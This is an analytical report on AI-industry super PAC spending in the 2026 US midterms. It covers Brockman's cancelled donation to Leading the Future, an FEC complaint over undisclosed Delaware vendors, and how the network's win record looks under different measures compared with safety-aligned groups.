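Stan, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that staff mainly objected that OpenAI's leadership was using the donation to try to block AI regulation. The charge was hard to answer because, in the three weeks after OpenAI published its support for the RAISE Act on 3 June, Think Big spent about $4 million, partly from Brockman's donation, to defeat the man who had drafted it.

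Brockman's defense was that he had acted in a personal capacity. This has some force, because OpenAI's employees relied on the same freedom when they gave to Bores, and it is not obvious why a president's donation should commit the company to a policy if an engineer's does not. But Brockman helps run OpenAI, and a legislator deciding whether to write an AI bill would reasonably take more notice of him than of an engineer. Brockman had also said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of LTF's spending decisions. This defense is weaker, because he could have objected publicly or asked the super PAC to change course, and there is no public sign that he did either while the campaign against Bores was running.

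Then in July, a group of employees said they would give more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which was on the other side. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) described the donations as a split within OpenAI that aligned the workers with its direct competitor. The sum was less than 1 percent of what the Brockmans had given, so the staff's influence came from their ability to make the Brockmans' gift awkward for a company that depends on its employees.

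According to Lovely's title, employees forced Brockman to back down, and Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company. Brockman's own message supports both accounts, since he gave the trouble LTF had caused at OpenAI as his reason. He did not say he had changed his mind about preemption or Bores.

But staff pressure may not fully explain the cancellation. LTF had told The New York Times in February that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. That deadline passed more than two months before Brockman's message, so he was already delaying the donation, or had already decided against it, before the argument on Slack. Neither LTF nor the Brockmans' representative would comment when the Times asked about the change.

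Brockman did not publicly announce the cancellation, so outsiders overestimated the network's prospects for most of the summer. Axios reported in July that LTF still had room to expand before November, but a month earlier Brockman had cancelled the gift that would have nearly doubled its reserves.

### Altman's remark

Soon after the news broke, on 5 October, Charles (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* that Sam Altman thought the AI industry's political spending was not working. "Flopped" is the headline's word, and "admits" makes the remark sound like a confession. By OpenAI's account, the company had spent nothing on elections, so Altman was judging spending by others, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

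The remark came at a convenient time for Altman. OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules, LTF had become a liability with Democrats, and in September more than 100 Democratic campaign workers had signed an open letter urging their party to refuse its money. He had good reason to distance OpenAI from the network whether or not its spending had worked. Still, few people were better placed to see how much goodwill OpenAI had lost over the money among politicians and its own employees.

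### A quarter without donations

LTF's report for July to September listed no new donations. Hashim and Irwin noted that a few days before the filing deadline, Politico reported that Jay Carney, who works for the investor Ron Conway, had said Conway regretted ever giving to the operation. Conway's $500,000 was a small part of the network's money, but his regret was embarrassing because he was a prominent Democratic donor and the network needed to look bipartisan.

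A spokesman for Public First said LTF's "biggest backers are walking away", according to Bot Mutiny. This was true of Brockman and Conway but not, on the public record, of a16z, the largest donor. If the Brockmans had paid in full, they and a16z would have contributed $50 million each. Without the Brockmans' second gift, a16z had supplied about two-thirds of the money the super PACs raised from outside donors. The phrase "OpenAI-backed" had always been imprecise, and by the autumn it was also misleading about who was paying for most of the network's work.

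### The Delaware companies

Public records identify the super PACs' donors but reveal much less about who received the money. The network paid more than $30 million through two companies registered in Delaware. American Mission paid Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big had paid Lantern Production Consultants $21.3 million by late October.

The Campaign Legal Center (2026) set out its objection in a complaint filed with the FEC on 5 May. Federal law, at 52 U.S.C. § 30104(b)(5)(A), requires a political committee to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year and give the date, amount and purpose of each payment. If Think Big hired a polling firm directly, its report would list that firm, but if it paid Lantern and Lantern paid the pollster, its report would list only Lantern.

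That arrangement can be legal. In a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC decided that a committee does not have to list the subcontractors of a genuine, independent vendor. The complaint argues that neither Delaware company meets those conditions.

| What the FEC relied on in 1983 | What the complaint found |
|---|---|
| The vendor was separate from the committee and shared no staff with it. | Both companies were formed on 30 October 2025, 15 days after Think Big registered. Their addresses are mail centers in Nevada. |
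| The two sides negotiated at arm's length. | Each committee sent at least 94 percent of its spending to its one company. |
| The vendor expected to have other clients. | Neither company has a website or any known client outside the LTF network. |

The range of work is also unusual. Think Big reported paying Lantern for research, polling, television, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting. Campaigns normally buy these services from different specialists. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the center, suggested that the real vendors might not want their names in FEC reports. A Democratic consultant who hoped to work for other Democrats would have had a reason to keep quiet about working on the campaign against Bores.

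Vendor names also matter because a super PAC can coordinate illegally with a candidate through a shared consultant. Reporters and rival campaigns cannot check for this if they do not know who the consultants are.

The evidence is circumstantial, since the complaint does not establish who owns or runs either company. The law is also unsettled. The FEC has acted against campaigns that hid payments by routing them through a vendor, including Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign, which paid an Iowa state senator this way. But in a 2022 case, three commissioners argued that a committee must name the final recipient only when the intermediary merely passes the money along. Under that narrower test, Summit Ridge and Lantern would probably not be in violation if they did substantial work themselves.

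LTF did not answer The Intercept's questions about the companies. Bot Mutiny notes that LTF had earlier defended its tactics as legal in a statement to Wired.

The FEC has not ruled on the complaint. It needs four commissioners to open an investigation or penalize anyone, and it had only two, both Democrats, throughout the 2026 campaign. Its backlog had grown to more than 300 cases by December. On 1 December a Senate committee approved two Republican nominees on a party-line vote (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was expected to confirm them on the evening of 7 December (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*).

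Even a restored commission may not act, because enforcement takes four votes and, with four members, a single commissioner could block an investigation. The five-year limit on civil penalties is less of an obstacle, since it would not begin to affect the network's first payments until late 2030.

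## What the spending bought: the races compared

The LTF network reported $37.6 million in independent expenditures across 50 races, by Citation Needed's count. It spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.6 million supporting Democrats and $8.2 million against one Democrat, Alex Bores. The total leaves out Build American AI's issue advertising and LTF's money for state races.

Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on 474 House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), so the LTF network's share was about 1 percent. Across all outside groups, 68 percent of the spending opposed a candidate, compared with 22 percent of the LTF network's spending, all of it against Bores. That is a low share for a network modeled on Fairshake, which built its reputation by attacking candidates.

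### How the measure changes the verdict

At least four of the candidates the network supported lost: Jesse Jackson Jr. in his March primary, and Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout in November. Together they had received about $7.7 million. The scores below count every other race as a win, so they are upper limits on the network's success.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Races won, with Bores's defeat as a success | 46 of 50 (92 percent) |
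| Dollars on the winning side, with Bores's defeat as a success | $29.9 million of $37.6 million (80 percent) |
| Dollars on the winning side, with Bores's defeat as a failure | $21.7 million of $37.6 million (58 percent) |
| Close general elections won | 1 of 4 (25 percent) |
| Dollars on the winning side in those four | $0.3 million of $6.6 million (4 percent) |

The network could accurately claim a score of 92 percent, and its critics could accurately claim 4 percent. The win rate is high because it gives every race the same weight, so a small sum for a safe incumbent counts as much as the $5.2 million for Graham. Weighting races by dollars spent corrects for this, but the result then changes by 22 percentage points depending on whether the $8.2 million spent against Bores is counted as a success. He lost to a co-sponsor of his own AI law, so the spending succeeded if the aim was to keep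 him out of Congress but failed if it was to gain a vote for preemption.

Dollar totals also give the network credit for spending that made no difference in November, such as its $1.1 million for Ritchie Torres, a Democrat in a safe New York seat. Counting only close general elections excludes such spending, but it leaves just four races, too few for a reliable percentage, and omits the primaries, where the network spent nearly three-quarters of its money.

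The win rate is somewhat meaningful for a group that wants a law passed, because a member from a safe seat has the same vote as one who won narrowly. It measures how many candidates the network backed are now in office, but not how many of them needed its help to win.

### Backing likely winners

A super PAC can raise its win rate without changing any result. Suppose it spends $5 million on a close Senate race and its candidate loses. If it also spends $100,000 on ads for each of nine incumbents who cannot realistically lose, its record goes from 0 for 1 to 9 for 10, even though only about 15 percent of its money supported winning candidates.

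Fairshake's 2026 record shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Its spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent, but White found that roughly half of its $154.5 million had gone to the losing side. Fairshake lost three of the four competitive general elections it entered.

A fairer test compares the number of winners with the number expected to win without any spending. In 2024 the crypto advocacy group Stand With Crypto endorsed 39 candidates. According to White, 27 of them had at least a 90 percent chance of winning, and 32 had at least a 75 percent chance. On those odds, about 28 of the 39 should have won even without the group, so only wins beyond that number could count in its favor.

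Nobody has published such odds for all of LTF's candidates, but many were obvious favorites. On election night, White's *Election results* listed Torres and Josh Gottheimer, both Democrats whom LTF had endorsed, as winners before any of the 16 competitive races with crypto or AI money had a result.

Money spent in a seat that is safe in November is not always wasted, because the primary may have been contested. For example, crypto and AI super PACs together spent $2.84 million supporting Torres, all but $5,000 of it in his primary. But in primaries too, the two industries had a higher success rate by seat than by dollar. White's tracker shows that their primary money met its goal in 80 of 88 seats, but only 72 percent of the dollars were on the winning side, because they spent more per seat, on average, where they lost.

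LTF's own primary record was better still. By early July, 25 of the 26 LTF-backed candidates who had faced primary voters had won. But Fortune (2026) wrote in late June that AI companies were "getting very little in return" across 35 elections. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told the magazine that it was too early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure.

### The close races in November

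The November results were a harder test. The vote shares below are from Sataua. Flint's and Buckhout's are from when they conceded, before the final tally.

| Candidate | Race | Network's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million | Lost, 46.7 to 51.1 percent |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana, 1st district | $590,428 | Lost, 45.7 to 51.5 percent |
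| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina, 1st district | $509,067 | Lost, 46.8 to 50.1 percent |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida, 25th district | $259,574 | Won, 51.5 to 46.4 percent |

The sum for Flint is lower than the $877,000 that Wieder reported after Flint's primary. Using Wieder's figure would lower the network's overall dollar-weighted score by less than a percentage point.

Experts disagreed about how many of these races were competitive. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) called South Carolina the only competitive race LTF entered, which makes the network's record 0 for 1. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counted South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, and concluded that the network had lost every competitive general election it entered, a record of 0 for 3. Gage mentioned Moskowitz's win separately; including it makes the record 1 for 4.

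The case for leaving out Buckhout is strong. The network paid for her advertising before her 3 March primary, eight months before the general election, and she won that primary. In the general election, Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her, more than LTF had spent to get her nominated. White therefore listed the race under "mixed results" rather than as a loss for the industry.

Flint similarly won his June primary by 30 points with the network's help, then lost the general election to the Democrat, Sam Forstag. Sledge found that by 26 October Graham was the only candidate in a contested general election on whom the network had spent general-election money. The network had helped choose the Republican nominees in Montana and North Carolina. Both lost after it left them without help in the autumn, even though it had tens of millions of dollars in the bank.

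Florida's 25th district was the only November race in which the two main AI networks opposed each other. Public First's Republican arm spent $857,426 on Scott Singer, more than three times what LTF's Think Big spent on his opponent, Moskowitz. Moskowitz won by about five points, but he was an incumbent Democrat in a very good year for Democrats, so the result is weak evidence of how well either network's advertising worked.

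LTF also endorsed Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, in the spring. He lost the general election, in which Guardrails Alliance opposed him. Accounts of LTF's record rarely mention this defeat. If the 50 races include it, the network's best possible win rate falls from 92 to 90 percent.

### Larger totals that include other groups

AI super PACs of every kind spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua, who took the figure from White's tracker. Both numbers are widely quoted, and both cover much more than LTF, whose network accounts for slightly less than half of the spending. Much of the rest came from groups that opposed LTF, so the total does not measure what the industry spent to avoid regulation.

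The other figure is White's count of nine losses in twelve competitive races, which she published the morning after the election. It covers both AI and crypto spending. The two industries' super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side in those races, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money for Ohio's Senate race, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted. White describes LTF spending in only two of the twelve races, South Carolina and North Carolina.

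Several of the other losses were by candidates backed by Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group outside the LTF network. It supported the Republican Senate candidates Susan Collins in Maine, Mike Rogers in Michigan, Ashley Hinson in Iowa and Roger Marshall in Kansas, who all lost. White's count also includes a success for Public First in Colorado, though she notes that other AI super PACs probably did not see it as a shared victory.

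Some totals for the pro-AI side are lower than $37.6 million. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, put the total at just over $29 million in late October, and Gage put it at $27.9 million on 6 November. Both probably left out the campaign against Bores, since the LTF network spent $29.4 million supporting candidates. Comparing $28 million with the safety groups' total therefore probably understates LTF's spending by about a quarter.

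### Public First and the other safety groups

Public First's record also depends on whether it is measured by races or by money. By early July it had supported candidates in 11 races, and all of them except Bores had won. It spent about $13 million on Bores, more than half of the roughly $23 million it spent on primaries. That total is an estimate, reached by subtracting LTF's spending of about $27.6 million from the two networks' combined $50.7 million.

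In November, Public First's results split almost entirely by party. Its four Democrats on Gage's list all won: Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. Of its five Republicans, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won, and he faced an independent rather than a Democrat. The four who lost were Singer, Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, and Rhett Marques in Alabama, on whose primary campaign Public First had spent $960,000.

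| Network | Democrats who won in November | Republicans who won in November |
|---|---|---|
| LTF (the four close races) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First (Gage's list) | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

A forecast that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have got 12 of these 13 results right. The network that paid for the advertising was a much weaker predictor than party. Public First did better than LTF in this group mainly because more of its candidates were Democrats.

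Tomorrow Together, another group that wanted tougher AI rules, opposed six candidates, and all of them lost. So did all five general-election targets of Guardrails Alliance, which also wanted tougher rules. Gage reports this as "11 for 11", but both groups opposed Husted, so the total is ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. She warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing to Democrats. Groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats, by Rouhandeh's figures, and almost any group with a similar list of targets would have looked effective in 2026.

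A national swing to Democrats cannot explain why Gomez, a Democratic incumbent, lost. His defeat is somewhat better evidence than the other results that a campaign against AI money can hurt a candidate, but it is only one race, and he may have had other weaknesses.

### The Democratic victory

Democrats won both houses of Congress, flipping more than 40 House seats. Hashim wrote the next morning that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats, by some measures their best result since Watergate. Vanden Heuvel (2026) wrote in *Final Thoughts on Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation* that they had taken at least five of the six Senate seats that the Cook Political Report, an election forecaster, rated toss-ups.

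Few people expected a victory on this scale. In *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, Yglesias (2026) writes that the national climate was just over four points more Democratic than public polls had suggested. He argues that readers should take this into account when judging the candidates he recommended to donors. The same applies to LTF, whose strategists chose most of their candidates months earlier and had no better polls.

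By a rough calculation, if the margin in each of LTF's close races had been four points better for the Republican, as the polls implied, Buckhout would have won by less than a point and Graham would have been within half a point of winning. Flint would still have lost by about two points, and Moskowitz would have kept his seat. The network's record would have been 2 for 4, or possibly 3 for 4, with the same candidates, advertisements and spending.

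The change of control also made the network's wins less useful. The majority party chairs the committees and largely decides which bills reach the floor. The network spent $29.4 million supporting candidates, 64 percent of it on Republicans, who will be in the minority in both houses from January 2027. Ted Cruz, who led the 2025 attempt at a moratorium, will no longer chair the Senate Commerce Committee, and Steve Scalise will no longer be House majority leader. A Republican whom LTF helped elect in a safe seat can still vote for preemption but will have little say over whether Congress votes on it.

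The new majority is also less friendly to the industry on data centers. Newsweek scored members of the outgoing Congress from one (skeptic) to five (booster), and on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, Rouhandeh reports. Torres had an overall AI score of 3.4, so the network has some allies in the majority who are friendlier to the industry than the average Democrat.

### Whether the money changed votes

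None of these scores measures the spending's effect, which is the difbetween what happened and what would have happened without the money. Torres won with LTF's support but would almost certainly have won without it. Graham lost with LTF's support. If the network hadn't spent money on her race, she might have lost by more, or by less, since her opponent used the money against her.

How a super PAC chooses its candidates makes the problem worse. LTF usually supported people who already led or had Trump's endorsement, so its candidates would have won more often than average even if its advertising had no effect. Conversely, a committee that spends only in the hardest races may lose most of them and still have moved many votes.

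Spending by other groups also makes the effect of each network's money harder to judge. In New York both AI networks spent millions, and in North Carolina one group spent on Buckhout's behalf in the primary while another attacked her in the autumn. If the two campaigns cancelled each other out, neither would appear to have had any effect. LTF was also rarely the only group spending for its candidate.

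A researcher could get closer to an answer by comparing voters in the same district who saw different amounts of the network's advertising, or by comparing polls from before and after a large ad purchase. White, Sataua and Gage do not attempt this, and it would be hard in most of the 50 races, where the sums were small and the outcome was never in doubt.

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Yet Hashim judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, because a voter who was always going to choose the Democrat may sincerely say that data centers mattered, and may say the same about prices and health care. In July, before the autumn campaign over data centers, Axios had found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

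Even if AI had a strong effect as an issue, LTF's money would not have caused it. The network seldom mentioned AI in its ads, and Chow attributes the backlash to data centers, which were unpopular in many places where the network spent nothing. If the network influenced voters' opinions of the industry, it was probably mainly through news coverage of its spending.

### What the network and its critics said

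In a statement to Politico, which Gage quotes, LTF called its work "a multi-cycle effort" and did not present November as a victory. It said that "2028 will show who actually cares". On that view, the midterms were the first stage of a longer campaign, and the allies LTF now has in both parties matter more than one Senate seat. Its remaining money makes this more credible than the usual excuse after a defeat, because a network with more than $20 million can start the next cycle without new donors.

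Public First's claims of victory go too far. It called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan, and its co-founder Brad Carson said, "We showed our might." But most of the Republicans it backed lost, and much of the industry's defeat came from a national swing that neither network caused.

WIRED reached a more modest conclusion, according to Stan's summary, that LTF had not really affected the midterms. This is the best-supported conclusion about the November general election, because the network spent so little on it. It fits less well with the primaries, where the network's advertising may have caused Bores to lose a close race.

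Critics also argued that LTF had lost its power to frighten politicians. After the New York primary, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said in Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* that the network had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as "not a particularly imposing" one. Hashim expected members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less after November.

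Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat in Ohio in 2024, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto company Coinbase, said that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career". Brown's return to the Senate made that warning much less convincing and damaged Fairshake's reputation, which LTF had tried to use. LTF never tested its own threat a second time, as the network spent nothing against Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 and ran for Congress in the same year as Bores.

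Still, legislators in safe seats have more to fear from primaries than from general elections, and tech money did better in primaries. By White's count, $30.8 million of the $48.5 million that crypto super PACs spent in competitive primaries and runoffs went to the winning side. A Democrat in a safe district who is considering an AI bill would learn little from Graham's defeat in South Carolina, and could still reasonably worry about a campaign like the one Bores faced.
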